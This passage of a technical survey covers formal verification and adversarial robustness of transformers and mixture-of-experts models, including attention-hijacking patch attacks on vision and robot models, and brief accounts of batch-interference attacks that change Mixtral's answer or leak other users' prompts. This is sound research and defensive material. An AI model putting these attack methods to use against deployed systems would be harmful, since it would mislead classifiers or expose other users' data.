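The other paper is by Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, and deals with the products of queries and keys. Let $q$ lie between $q^L$ and $q^U$, and $k$ between $k^L$ and $k^U$. Since $(q - q^L)(k^U - k)$ and $(q^U - q)(k - k^L)$ can't be negative, multiplying them out gives two upper bounds:

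$$qk \le k^U q + q^L k - q^L k^U, \qquad qk \le k^L q + q^U k - q^U k^L.$$

If both numbers lie between 0 and 1, these reduce to $qk \le q$ and $qk \le k$. At $q = 0.9$ and $k = 0.2$, the product is 0.18 and the bounds are 0.9 and 0.2, so the second is tighter. If the values are swapped, the first is tighter. An earlier method from 2020 always uses the first. Taking the smaller of the two at every point would be more precise, but the result isn't linear, and passing it through many layers would multiply the number of cases.

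Liu and colleagues write the smaller of two bounds $u_1$ and $u_2$ as

$$\min(u_1, u_2) = u_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(u_1 - u_2).$$

This ReLU isn't part of the transformer. It comes from the verifier, which can now apply techniques developed for ReLU networks. One of them replaces $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ with the lower bound $\alpha t$, for any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. The upper bound on the product then becomes

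$$qk \le (1 - \alpha)\, u_1 + \alpha\, u_2,$$

which is linear and sound for every such $\alpha$. The verifier can choose $\alpha$ separately for each product by a simple rule, or optimize all of them together with the methods used to train networks. It can stop as soon as the bound on the final output is good enough.

The experiments used ten text classifiers that judge whether reviews are positive or negative. Eight were transformers with one, two, three or six layers, eight attention heads and vectors of length 512. The other two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. Each model had 140 problems. In each problem, the vector of one word could move by a limited amount while the rest of the sentence stayed fixed, and the verifier searched for the largest limit at which it could prove that the classification would not change. The results are therefore certified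 distances, not the share of sentences certified at a fixed distance.

With one layer, the new method did about as well as the old one on one of the two datasets and slightly better on the other. With six layers, the simple rule increased the certified distance by a factor of up to 1.8, and optimization increased it by a factor of up to 3.6. For TinyBERT, the largest improvement was a factor of about 2.7. But when Liu and colleagues compared methods at a fixed distance on a three-layer model, optimization improved the lower bound on the classifier's margin by an average of only 0.46%. Optimization is also slow. With six layers, it took about 16 minutes per problem on one dataset, while the old method took 11 seconds and the simple rule took 13.

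The certificates cover changes to a word's vector, and most vectors near a word don't correspond to any other word. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these certificates may have limited practical meaning for text. An attacker who replaces a word with a synonym may move its vector well beyond the certified distance.

### Transformers in the 2026 competition

One of the 24 benchmarks in the 2026 competition's main track consists of two vision transformers. α,β-CROWN's developers proposed it and kept the models small so that verification would be feasible. One model has two layers and the other has three, with three attention heads each and between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. They classify small colour photographs into ten classes with about 60% and 62% accuracy. For each of 200 problems, the verifier has 100 seconds to decide whether changing every pixel by up to 1/255 can change the label.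 The developers had already removed most pictures they could successfully attack, and those that basic bound propagation could certify.

α,β-CROWN won the competition, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Of the 209 that it didn't solve, at least 91 were in other benchmarks, so it must have solved at least 82 of the 200 transformer problems. This isn't an estimate of how often small vision transformers are robust, because the designers had selected difficult cases. But it does show that current tools can prove properties of networks with attention while every pixel varies at once.

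The models' small size is a more serious limitation. VGG-16, a convolutional network used in another benchmark in the same track, has 138 million parameters, about 1,800 times as many as the larger vision transformer, though some of that benchmark's problems change only one pixel. The transformers also have simplified normalization. In a standard transformer, each layer rescales a token's vector by its own standard deviation, so this operation also depends on the input. The competition models use fixed scaling instead, and Liu and colleagues' models leave out the standard deviation.

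Larger networks with attention are easier to verify when few inputs can vary. In one benchmark, a network generates a picture of a car at a given distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier has to prove that the estimate is close to the given distance. Some of the networks are convolutional and others are vision transformers, with between 500,000 and 68 million parameters in total. But together, the two networks have only five inputs, which are the distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. α,β-CROWN and another tool each solved 20 of the 21 problems. The number of inputs that can vary seems to matter at least as much as whether the network uses attention.

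All these certificates also depend on the verifier's software being correct. CoVeNN's soundness theorem assumes that the verifier inside it is sound. In the 2026 competition, the organizers recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT and one for α,β-CROWN. That count includes cases where a tool reported a violation without a valid counterexample, which would not produce a false certificate. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues would like to require a proof whenever a tool reports that no counterexample exists.

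## A complete proof for a small attention model

The verifiers in the previous section mostly certify a network around one input at a time. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead proved how often a small transformer is right over all possible inputs. They trained 151 models, from different random starts, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest.

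There are $64^4$, or 16,777,216, possible inputs, few enough to try them all. On average, the models are right on 99.92% of them, although training used only 384,000 random sequences. Gross and colleagues call a proof compact if it takes much less computation than trying every input. Comparing the accuracy a compact proof guarantees with the known true accuracy shows how much the proof misses.

### Where to attend and what to copy

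Each model has one attention layer with a single head and no dense layer, and gives its answer at the last position. Gross and colleagues split it into two parts. The first determines where the model attends, and is equivalent to a table that lists, for each possible last number, the attention score of each of the other numbers. The second determines what the model copies, and is equivalent to a table of how much attending to each number adds to the logit (the output score) of each possible answer. The last number also affects the answer through a direct path that bypasses attention.

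They then used mechanistic interpretability, which means working out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned. A number's attention score rises by about 1.24 for each increase of 1 in the number, almost regardless of the last number in the sequence. A number therefore gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and about 41 times as much as the number three below. Attending to a number mostly raises that number's logit. This copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers. Position and the direct path have little effect.

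A program computes every bound from the actual weights, so the bounds hold even if this description is mistaken, although a mistake could make them weak.

### Why three distinct numbers are enough

Let $m$ be the largest number in a sequence, $q$ the last one, and $c$ some wrong answer. Leaving position aside for now, the logit of $m$ exceeds that of $c$ by

$$M = d(q) + \sum_i a_i\, v(t_i), \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{s(q,t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(q,t_j)}},$$

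where $v(t)$ is how much more attending to $t$ adds to the logit of $m$ than to that of $c$, and $d(q)$ is the same difference for the direct path. The attention weights sum to one, so $d(q)$ can go inside the sum:

$$M = \frac{\sum_i e^{s(q,t_i)}\,\bigl(v(t_i) + d(q)\bigr)}{\sum_j e^{s(q,t_j)}}.$$

Every token affects every weight through the denominator, but the denominator is positive and the same for all terms, so it can't change the sign of $M$. The model therefore prefers $m$ to $c$ exactly when the numerator is positive. With $m$, $q$ and $c$ fixed, the numerator is a sum with one term per token, and no term depends on the other tokens. This attention layer therefore behaves like an additive model in determining which answer the model prefers.

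In the sequence 8, 7, 9, 5, the right answer is 9 and the wrong answer under consideration is 8. This table uses invented figures in which attention triples with each step.

| Number | Unnormalized attention | Support for 9 over 8 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 81 | 10 | 810 |
| 8 | 27 | −10 | −270 |
| 7 | 9 | −4 | −36 |
| 5 | 1 | −2 | −2 |

The products add up to 502, so the model scores 9 above the wrong answer. If the 8 and the 7 are replaced with two 8s, the sequence 8, 8, 9, 5 gives 268, and with two 7s, 7, 7, 9, 5 gives 736. The original 502 is the average of these two sums, so it must be positive if they both are. The same argument works for every wrong answer.

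The proof therefore only needs to check sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last, and one other, which may occur several times. Every check must include the last number because it affects all the scores, and the largest because it determines the right answer. Suppose 9 occurs once among the first three positions and 5 comes last. The two remaining positions can hold any numbers from 0 to 8, which gives 243 sequences. Nine checks, one for each number from 0 to 8, can certify them all.

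The method can also fail to certify a correct answer. If the support for 9 at the number 8 were −16 instead of −10, the sequence 8, 8, 9, 5 would sum to −56 and fail. The verifier would then leave out every sequence in this group that contains an 8, including 8, 7, 9, 5, which the model still gets right with a sum of 340. It would certify 192 of the 243.

Position has a small effect in the trained models. It multiplies a token's attention by a positive factor, so two copies of the worse number still give a sum at least as bad as the mixture. The verifier assumes the worst order for each combination. It separately adds the worst effect position could have on what the model copies, and it also bounds the direct path separately. This leaves 178,816 combinations to check instead of nearly 17 million sequences.

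### What the proof costs and certifies

Trying every sequence takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations. The three-number proof takes about $2^{25}$, roughly four million times fewer, and certifies an accuracy of at least 95.31% on average. Part of this reduction comes from reusing the score and copying tables after computing them once. An even shorter proof takes $2^{21}$ operations and certifies 70.2%.

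Gross and colleagues repeated the exercise with longer sequences. The table gives averages over 151 models for each length. They could feasibly try every sequence only for length 4, so they estimated the true accuracies for the other lengths from samples.

| Length | True accuracy | Operations, every sequence | Operations, three-number proof | Certified, three-number proof | Certified, shorter proof |
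|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | 70.2% |
| 5 | 99.90% | $2^{54}$ | $2^{26}$ | 94.1% | 70.5% |
| 10 | 99.88% | $2^{86}$ | $2^{28}$ | 91.4% | 67.4% |
| 20 | 99.5% | $2^{148}$ | $2^{29}$ | 88.4% | 56.1% |

For sequences of length 20, the exhaustive check would take about $2^{70}$ times as much compute as training GPT-3, whereas the three-number proof takes less than two minutes. The proof still checks full-length sequences, but it avoids the explosion in the number of combinations of different tokens.

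The certified figure is a share of all sequences, each counted equally. The verifier checks sequences in groups, and when a group passes, it has proved that the model's answer is right for every sequence in that group. At length 4, these proofs cover about 16 million individual sequences for the average model. Weighting the groups differently can give a bound for another input distribution. The theorems treat the model's weights as exact real numbers, while the program uses rounded arithmetic, and Gross and colleagues leave that gap to later work.

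### How small errors make a bound empty

The computation required for the three-number proof grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. A language model with 50,000 tokens would have more than $10^{14}$ combinations of three tokens, even before counting repetitions. Gross and colleagues therefore tried 100 proofs whose computation grows only with the square of the vocabulary size.

In these proofs, the verifier groups all numbers that are far enough below the largest. It combines the most harmful attention and the most harmful copying in that group, even if no single number has both. It counts a sequence as wrong if any other number is too close to the largest.

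Taking the worst case of each term separately can also miss a cancellation between them, as with the shared feature in Refaeli and colleagues' example. If one of the two terms depends mostly on the shared variable and only slightly on something else, one can move its average for each value of the shared variable into the other term. The large parts then cancel before the verifier takes any minimum. Without this step, the proof that certifies 70.2% certifies only 34.9%.

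Verification is harder when the verifier tries to avoid computing the full table of attention scores. The table is the product of four matrices. It has a very simple structure because one pattern, "larger numbers get higher scores", is about 620 times as strong as the next. The verifier can keep the simple part of each matrix and bound the effect of the rest.

In the model examined most closely, the remainders change the difference between two scores by less than 1.85. Increasing the number by one changes the score by about 7, so the true error is harmless. But finding the 1.85 requires multiplying the matrices, which the proof was meant to avoid. Combining the most that each of the four remainders could stretch any vector avoids this multiplication, but gives a bound of 43, or about six steps. The Frobenius norm, a measure of matrix size that takes less computation, gives 2,732, or about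 390 steps. There are only 63 steps from 0 to 63, so a verifier that allows for this much error can't rule out that the model attends to 0 instead of 63.

Such bounds grow quickly because they assume each matrix's error points in exactly the direction the next matrix amplifies most. The actual remainders look like noise, and their effects mostly don't add up this way. A better method, based on differences within each row, lowers the bound to 5.67 with some of the multiplication and 97 with none. On average, proofs that allow some multiplication for the scores certify 67.5%, and those that avoid it certify 31.6%. With a crude bound on the direct path, the certificate covered only about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences.

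Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate. If so, a short worst-case proof may not exist even for a model that works well. They suggest that estimates of typical behaviour might have to replace worst-case bounds. Depth would make the problem worse, because if each layer made a bound five times too large, the bound would be almost ten million times too large after ten layers.

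### A second head or a second layer

The three-number argument needs a single denominator, so it can fail for one layer with two attention heads. Suppose the numbers $x$ and $y$ get nearly all the attention in both heads, and when both are present, head 1 attends to $x$ and head 2 attends to $y$. In head 1, $x$ contributes −1 to the margin and $y$ contributes 2. In head 2, $x$ contributes 2 and $y$ contributes −1. A sequence with only $x$ in the free positions has a margin of 1, and so does one with only $y$. With both present, each head contributes −1, so the margin is −2. Multiplying the margin by both denominators gives a sum with terms for pairs of tokens, so checking one free number at a time is no longer enough for a proof.

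A dense layer after attention can cause the same failure. Let attention average the free tokens, with $x$ counting as 0 and $y$ as 1, and call the average $u$. Two ReLU units can compute $|u - 0.5|$. If the margin is $|u - 0.5| - 0.1$, it is 0.4 when the free tokens are all $x$ or all $y$, but −0.1 when half are $x$ and half are $y$.

In a second attention layer, the mixture can also change which positions get attention. A score is a product of a query and a key, so it can equal $40u(1-u)$, which is 0 when all the free tokens are the same and 10 when half are $x$ and half are $y$. Suppose a position with this score supports the wrong answer, and one with a constant score of 5 supports the right answer. The position that supports the wrong answer gets 0.7% of the attention when the free tokens are all the same, and 99.3% when they are split evenly. Checks that repeat one free token never produce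 the mixture that redirects the attention. A mixture-of-experts router after the first attention layer could switch experts in the same way.

No formula for a sufficient test length works for all the idealized two-layer models discussed earlier, but a particular two-layer model could have a short proof. The proof would have to establish which mixtures the first layer can produce and how the second layer responds to them. If it bounds each layer separately, errors can compound again.

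### Later proofs of this kind

Later work extended compact proofs to dense layers, but in models without input-dependent attention. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. They fixed the attention weights on the two numbers at one half, so the attention layer averages them. They asked how the 512 ReLU units that follow turn this average into the right answer.

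They found that the units approximate an integral,

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b) + \phi\right)\right]\cos(kc + 2\phi)\, d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\bigl(k(a+b-c)\bigr),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the inputs, $c$ is a possible answer and $k$ is one of a few frequencies. The right side is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. Each unit acts like one rectangle under the curve, so the verifier can bound the error from the widths of the rectangles and the steepest slope of the curve, without trying all the inputs. In the main model, the bound is between 48% and 70% of the size of the integral, depending on the frequency. The actual error is only 3% to 5%. A bound below 100% shows that the explanation captures something real about the layer, but it isn't a certificate of the model's accuracy.

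Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, obtained accuracy bounds for networks with one hidden layer and no attention. Each network takes two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects and must output the result of doing one after the other. The verifier uses an explanation of the network to build an idealized version whose symmetry guarantees the same margin for every pair of inputs, so a single run is enough to check it. The verifier then bounds how far the real network's outputs can be from the idealized ones. If the margin is larger than this bound, the real network is also correct.

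Of 100 trained networks, 45 received a bound of at least 95%. The average was 50.4%, because some results were near 100% and the rest were at 0%. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks didn't fit the explanation. Among the 55 networks that showed neither of the two deviations they identified, the average bound was 91.7%. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. A verifier built on an earlier published explanation certified 0% for every network. Networks with the same design and task can need different proofs because training gives them different internal algorithms.

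*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs mainly as a way to grade such explanations by how strong the guarantees they support are and how much computation those guarantees take to prove. Papernotes' *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* summarizes a 2026 method that uses the verifiers from the previous section to find circuits, small parts of a network that reproduce some of its behaviour. The method proves that a circuit stays faithful to the network throughout a continuous range of inputs, which Lee and colleagues' tests of reassembled classifiers could not do.

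Gross and colleagues say it is an open question whether compact proofs can scale to larger models. They expect the answer to depend largely on whether researchers can understand large models in enough detail.

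## Experiments that change attention and expert selection

Nobody has a complete proof of this kind for a large language model, so most of what we know about routing in larger models comes from experiments. Researchers change a small part of the input, or only the rounding of the arithmetic, then measure the change in attention or expert selection and check whether the answer also changes.

### One token that attracts nearly all the attention

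In a vision transformer, a small patch can coincide with a single token. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) showed that controlling this token can be enough to redirect the attention of nearly all the others. The paper starts with a simplified attention layer in which each token is a vector $x_j$ of $d$ random numbers with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. Each token's query is $-w x_j$ and its key is $w x_j$. The attacker can change each coordinate of the first token by at most $\epsilon$, and succeeds if at least 95% of positions give that token at least 99% of their attention.

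Suppose the attacker lowers every coordinate of the first token by $\epsilon$. The score that position $j$ gives it then rises by

$$\frac{w^2 \epsilon}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_i x_{j,i} \approx w^2 \epsilon\, \mu \sqrt{d}.$$

This formula accounts for the three conditions that made the attack easier in the simulations: large weights, high dimension and inputs that aren't centred on zero. With $w = 1$, $\mu = 1$ and $d = 64$, a change of 1.25 per coordinate raises a token's score by about 10. If 197 tokens start with equal scores, this increases that token's share of the attention from 0.5% to 99.1%. With $w = 2$, a change of 0.31 has the same effect. If the inputs are centred on zero, the sum is negative as often as it is positive, so a change that raises the token's score at some positions lowers it at others.

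Trained vision transformers mostly meet these conditions. Their vectors are long, and their normalization layers usually leave a non-zero mean. Training also makes the weights large. In the first layer of ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, the product of the query and key matrices can stretch a vector by a factor of 61, compared with 0.8 before training. For DeiT-B, which has the same architecture but a different training recipe, the factor is 175.

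### Why ordinary tests missed the weakness

Testers usually search for a harmful patch by following the gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change to each pixel. For an attention layer with weights $a_{ij}$ and values $v_j$, a tiny change has two effects:

$$d o_i = \sum_j (d a_{ij})\, v_j + \sum_j a_{ij}\, (d v_j).$$

The first sum is the effect of redirecting attention, and the second is the effect of changing the content being attended to. Lovisotto and colleagues found that the first was typically about 20 times smaller than the second, so a gradient search proceeds almost as if the attention weights were constant.

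But a large increase in a token's score can have a large effect even where the slope is small. If a token has an attention weight of 0.001, a linear estimate from the softmax's slope at that point is that raising the token's score by 10 would increase its weight to about 0.011. The true result is 0.957. To get around the small slope, Lovisotto and colleagues gave the search the additional goal of raising the patch's scores before the softmax.

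The test used 1,000 ImageNet pictures with a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, the size of one token, in the top left corner. The patch covers 0.5% of a 224-pixel picture and 0.17% of a 384-pixel one. The table gives the share of pictures that each model still classified correctly. Momentum means the search averages its direction over several steps.

| Model | No patch | Random search | Gradient search | With momentum | With momentum and attention goal |
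|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 80.6% | 70.8% | 55.1% | 49.0% | – |
| ViT-T | 73.5% | 18.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 49.8% | 13.5% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, 384 pixels | 86.4% | 65.9% | 31.2% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 57.3% | 36.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, 384 pixels | 82.0% | 71.2% | 58.8% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

A harmful patch exists for nearly every picture, but a tester who relied on random search would have concluded that ViT-B withstands such patches on half of them. Attention explains only part of this gap. Adding momentum lowered the share of pictures on which ViT-B withstood the attack by about ten percentage points, and adding the attention goal lowered it by another three.

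The comparison with the convolutional network depends on where the patch is. Moving it to the centre lowered ResNet-50's accuracy under attack from 49.0% to 31.1%, while ViT-B's stayed near zero. DeiT-B on 384-pixel pictures still got at least 42.3% right, more than ResNet-50, but the patch covered a smaller share of its picture. ViT-B and DeiT-B have the same architecture, so the large difference between them must come from training. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) notes that studies disagree about whether transformers are more or less robust than convolutional networks.

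The effect of distant inputs is easiest to see in object detection. DETR passes the output of a convolutional network to a transformer, which detects the objects. On 100 pictures, one version had an average precision of 54.4 out of 100. An ordinary gradient search for a patch covering less than 0.64% of the picture lowered this to 31.8, and adding the attention goal lowered it to 2.1. Lovisotto and colleagues ignored detections that mostly overlapped the patch, so the detector was missing objects elsewhere in the picture. Targeting only the attention in the first transformer layer, without using the detector's output, worked just as well on this version. The most resistant of the four versions tested still had a precision of 21.0. Checking each object with the rest of the picture greyed out wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the patch would have been greyed out too.

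### Patches and robots

The same weakness appears in newer models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) describes patches optimized to draw attention from the words that matter for the robot's next action. *STRAP-ViT* (2026), which proposes a defence for vision transformers, also attributes the strength of such patches to the attention they draw.

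*DRIFT* (Tae and Lee, 2026) tested two robot models, π0 and its successor π0.5, which start from random noise and refine it into a movement in ten steps. An earlier benchmark had found this kind of model notably robust. In simulation, a patch covering about 2% of the wrist camera's picture made π0 fail on 99.8% of the tasks it could otherwise do. A patch of random pixels made it fail on 3.7%, and patches found by two earlier search methods made it fail on 13.2% and 25.3%, the second with a patch four times as large. π0.5 withstood the small patch better, but a patch covering about 8% of the picture made it fail on 99.3% of its tasks. As with the image classifiers, the earlier tests had overstated the models' robustness.

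Tae and Lee's search targeted the first refinement step and had no explicit attention goal. In a task where the robot had to pick up a bowl, the patch still received 28% to 33% of the attention from the word "bowl" to the wrist picture, compared with 1.7% for the same area without the patch. This is a correlation in a single task, so the redirected attention may be a side effect rather than the cause of the failure.

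Tae and Lee's results also show that a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. Compressing the images as JPEGs reduced the attack's success rate to 2% in one test, but the rate rose to 28.7% when they designed the patch to account for compression. The patch certificates described earlier avoid this problem because they cover every possible patch of a given size.

### Two sources of sensitivity in a mixture of experts

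For expert selection, there is a mathematical analysis as well as experiments. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, bound this constant for a smooth version of the layer, which runs all the experts and averages their outputs:

$$f(x) = \sum_i p_i(x) f_i(x), \qquad p_i(x) = \frac{e^{s_i \cdot x}}{\sum_j e^{s_j \cdot x}}.$$

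Here $s_i$ is the router's weight vector for expert $i$. Let $L_i$ be the Lipschitz constant of that expert, and let $\bar{s}(x) = \sum_j p_j(x) s_j$ be the average weight vector. Then

$$L_f \le \max_i L_i + \sup_x \left\| \sum_i p_i(x) f_i(x) \bigl(s_i - \bar{s}(x)\bigr) \right\|.$$

The first term covers changes within the experts, and the second covers changes in how the router weights them. With two experts that each output a single number, the expression inside the second term simplifies to

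$$p_1 (1 - p_1)\, |f_1 - f_2|\, \|s_1 - s_2\|.$$

If the experts output 1 and −1 and the router vectors are 10 apart, this is 5 where the router weights the experts equally, but only 0.2 where it gives one expert 99% of the weight. If the outputs are instead 1 and 0.9, it is at most 0.25. The router is therefore a problem only where it gives nearly equal weight to experts with very different outputs.

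Real models select a few experts and skip the rest, and the bound doesn't cover them. Multiplying the router's weights by 100 sharpens the router and raises the 5 to 500. In the limit, the layer's output jumps from one expert's output to the other's. A function with a jump has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the bound can explain why a model is sensitive but can't certify one that uses top-k selection.

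The first term can be smaller than for a dense model. Puigcerver and colleagues consider linear experts with fixed routing, where each expert's data lie in a separate subspace at right angles to the others. A single linear model that fits all the data must combine all the experts' weight vectors. With four experts whose weight vectors have length 1, the combined vector has length 2, so the single model is twice as sensitive as each expert. With $E$ equally sensitive experts, it is $\sqrt{E}$ times as sensitive. The single model can also be less sensitive than the experts. If two experts receive inputs that are mirror images of each other but have the same targets, the best single linear model outputs zero for every input, so its sensitivity is lower than either expert's.

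*Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (2026) distinguishes noise that leaves the routing intact from noise that sends inputs to the wrong expert. When inputs are misrouted, a dense model may do better in some cases, because a specialized expert receives inputs it wasn't trained for.

### An image model that withstands changes of expert

Puigcerver and colleagues also attacked a dense vision transformer and V-MoE, a version of it in which every second dense layer is replaced by 32 experts, two of which process each token. V-MoE misclassified 17.8% of unaltered ImageNet pictures and the dense model 19.3%. When a gradient search changed every pixel slightly, V-MoE still made fewer errors over a wide range of attack strengths. The same was true with a stronger search, and after both models had trained on attacked pictures.

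V-MoE uses 12.4 billion operations per image and the dense model uses 8.9 billion, so the comparison isn't quite even. A larger dense model performed about as well as V-MoE but used 17.9 billion operations per image.

V-MoE's accuracy held up even though the attacks often changed which experts were selected. Puigcerver and colleagues measured the overlap between the experts selected before and after the attack, dividing the number in both sets by the number in either. When one of a token's two experts changes, the overlap is one third. In the first expert layer, the average overlap fell to about 0.8 under the ordinary search and about 0.5 under the stronger one. An average of 0.5 would result if three quarters of the tokens had one expert replaced and the rest kept both.

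They suggest that experts give similar outputs for tokens near the border between them, which would make the second term of their bound small and many changes of expert harmless. But this is a hypothesis about trained models, and a verifier would have to prove it for each border. Gradient searches could also be too optimistic here, as they were for attention. The gradient contains no information about the output of an expert that the router hasn't selected.

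### How often the experts change

More recently, Li and Wicker (2026), in *Variational Routing*, added random noise to the vectors that enter each layer of a Qwen language model and measured the overlap in selected experts. The overlap was 0.938 at a noise level of 0.001 and 0.532 at 0.01. This model uses four experts per token, and replacing one of them gives an overlap of 0.6, so the average token lost slightly more than one expert at the higher noise level.

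The noise that Li and Wicker describe as minimal is larger than its stated level suggests, because they set the level as a fraction of the whole vector's length and then apply it to each coordinate. For a vector with 2,048 coordinates, a level of 0.01 produces noise about 45% as long as the vector, and a level of 0.001 produces noise about 4.5% as long. Routing was therefore fairly stable under small noise. CertMoE's tests altered the text instead, and more than half of the tokens changed experts.

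Stable expert shares are weak evidence of stable routing, because tokens can switch experts without changing the shares. *FaceMoE* (2026) reports that the three experts in a face recognition model each kept about a third of the tokens under attack, and concludes that the router isn't sensitive to small changes. But if 1,000 tokens moved from expert 1 to expert 2 and another 1,000 moved the other way, the shares would stay the same. Establishing that the routing is stable requires comparing how each token is routed with and without the attack.

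The router can choose different experts even when the text is unchanged. In reinforcement learning, developers often generate text with one program and train on it with another, and these programs round numbers differently. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on 2,048 mathematics problems and passed the same text through both programs. About 10% of the router's selections differed, and 94% of tokens were sent to a different expert in at least one layer.

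To find out how much these flips affected the output, Ma and colleagues recorded the experts selected by the first program and made the second use the same ones. They measured the difference between the two programs' output probabilities using the KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical.

| Model | KL divergence between the two programs |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, each program selects its own experts | 0.0015 |
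| Qwen3-30B-A3B, same experts in both | 0.00075 |
| Qwen3-8B, a dense model | 0.00064 |

Making both programs use the same experts removed most of the difference from the dense model, although the rounding still differed. The average divergence was small throughout, so most flips can't have mattered much, but a few did. Large discrepancies, where one program gave a token more than twice the probability the other did, were about ten times as common in the mixture of experts as in the dense model. Using the same experts removed about nine tenths of them.

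Developers have since adopted this replay of expert selections because the mismatch can destabilize training. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with one expert per token, for which replay allowed learning rates that had previously been too unstable. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a training system, also includes replay. *Relax* (2026), which describes another training system, reports that replay reduced the mismatch in Qwen3-30B-A3B's output probabilities by about 38%, but that the model's rewards rose in the same way without it.

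Suppose each token goes to one expert and each router score can change by at most $\delta$. A token is guaranteed to keep its expert if the leading score is more than $2\delta$ ahead of the next, which follows from the analysis in *Rethinking Sparse Mixture of Experts from a Unified Perspective* (2025). If the top two scores are 2.00 and 1.99, the selection could change once $\delta$ exceeds 0.005. If they are 2.00 and 1.00, $\delta$ would have to exceed 0.5.

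### When other people's requests change the answer

The batch-dependent designs mentioned earlier matter most when a company processes many users' requests together to use its hardware more efficiently, because one user's answer can then depend on what the others sent.

One cause is a limit on how many tokens each expert accepts. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, give the usual formula. For a batch of $T$ tokens, $n$ experts and $k$ experts per token, the limit is

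$$\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{k\,C\,T}{n}\right),$$

where $C$ determines how much spare room there is. With eight requests of 12 tokens each, eight experts, two experts per token and $C = 1$, each expert accepts 24 of the 96 tokens. If 24 tokens from earlier requests have already filled an expert, the next token that selects it has to skip it or go to another. The same token would have reached that expert in a different batch.

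This can change the final answer. Hayes and colleagues added a limit of 38 tokens to Mixtral-8x7B, which has none by default, and found other requests that changed its most likely answer to "1+1" from 2 to 1. Removing the limit or setting it to the size of the whole batch ($C = 4$ in this example) fixes the problem completely, because each expert then has room for every token that selects it, but this wastes some memory and computation. A larger $C$ or a random order of requests makes interference harder but doesn't rule it out.

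The second cause is expert-choice routing across the whole batch, where a token can lose its place with an expert because another user's token scores higher. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) shows that this dependence can reveal one user's text to another, though only under strong assumptions about what the attacker controls. Having each expert choose among the tokens of one request at a time would remove the dependence between users.

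Both problems disappear when each token selects its own experts and no expert has a limit on how many tokens it processes. Many current open models meet the first condition. Li and Wicker report that every open model in the top 50 of LMArena, a public ranking of language models, is a mixture of experts, and they describe top-k selection for each token as the standard. Ma and colleagues describe Qwen3's selection this way, and ZAYA1-8B also selects experts token by token. The second condition can depend on the software that runs the model, so it can't be checked from the published weights alone.

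### Getting the same answer in every batch

Even without these designs, rounding can make an answer depend on the batch. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in an order that depends on batch size, so the same request can produce slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times.

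Rounding differences also affect dense models. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through a dense Llama model, first one at a time and then in changing batches. The first few hundred tokens were typically identical, but once one token differed, the rest usually did too, because the model generates each token from the ones before it. In a mixture of experts, the same rounding differences can also change which experts the router selects.

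*CoRun* (2026) defines a computation as batch-invariant if a request gets the same output regardless of what else is in the batch and where the request is placed. The standard way to achieve this is to add numbers in the same fixed order for every batch size. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab proposed this method, and vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, now offer it.

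The method is slow because it rules out the fastest order for each batch. Gond and colleagues measured a system that produced 931 tokens per second for 11 requests. When one of the 11 needed a reproducible answer, the whole batch had to use the slower method, and the speed fell to 415 tokens per second. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a similar drop in speed of up to 52% for Llama-3 models. Gond and colleagues suggest that this slowdown may be why people mostly use reproducible inference for debugging and verification rather than for serving users.

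Some approaches take less computation. Gond and colleagues generate text with the fast methods, then recompute it in fixed-size groups and go back to wherever a token differs. More than half of the requests in their tests needed no correction. *CoRun* instead pads batches to repeatable sizes, so that the fast methods add numbers in the same order each time. Different hardware can still round differently, and *IsoMoE* addresses one such case, in which some experts run on the CPU and others on the GPU.

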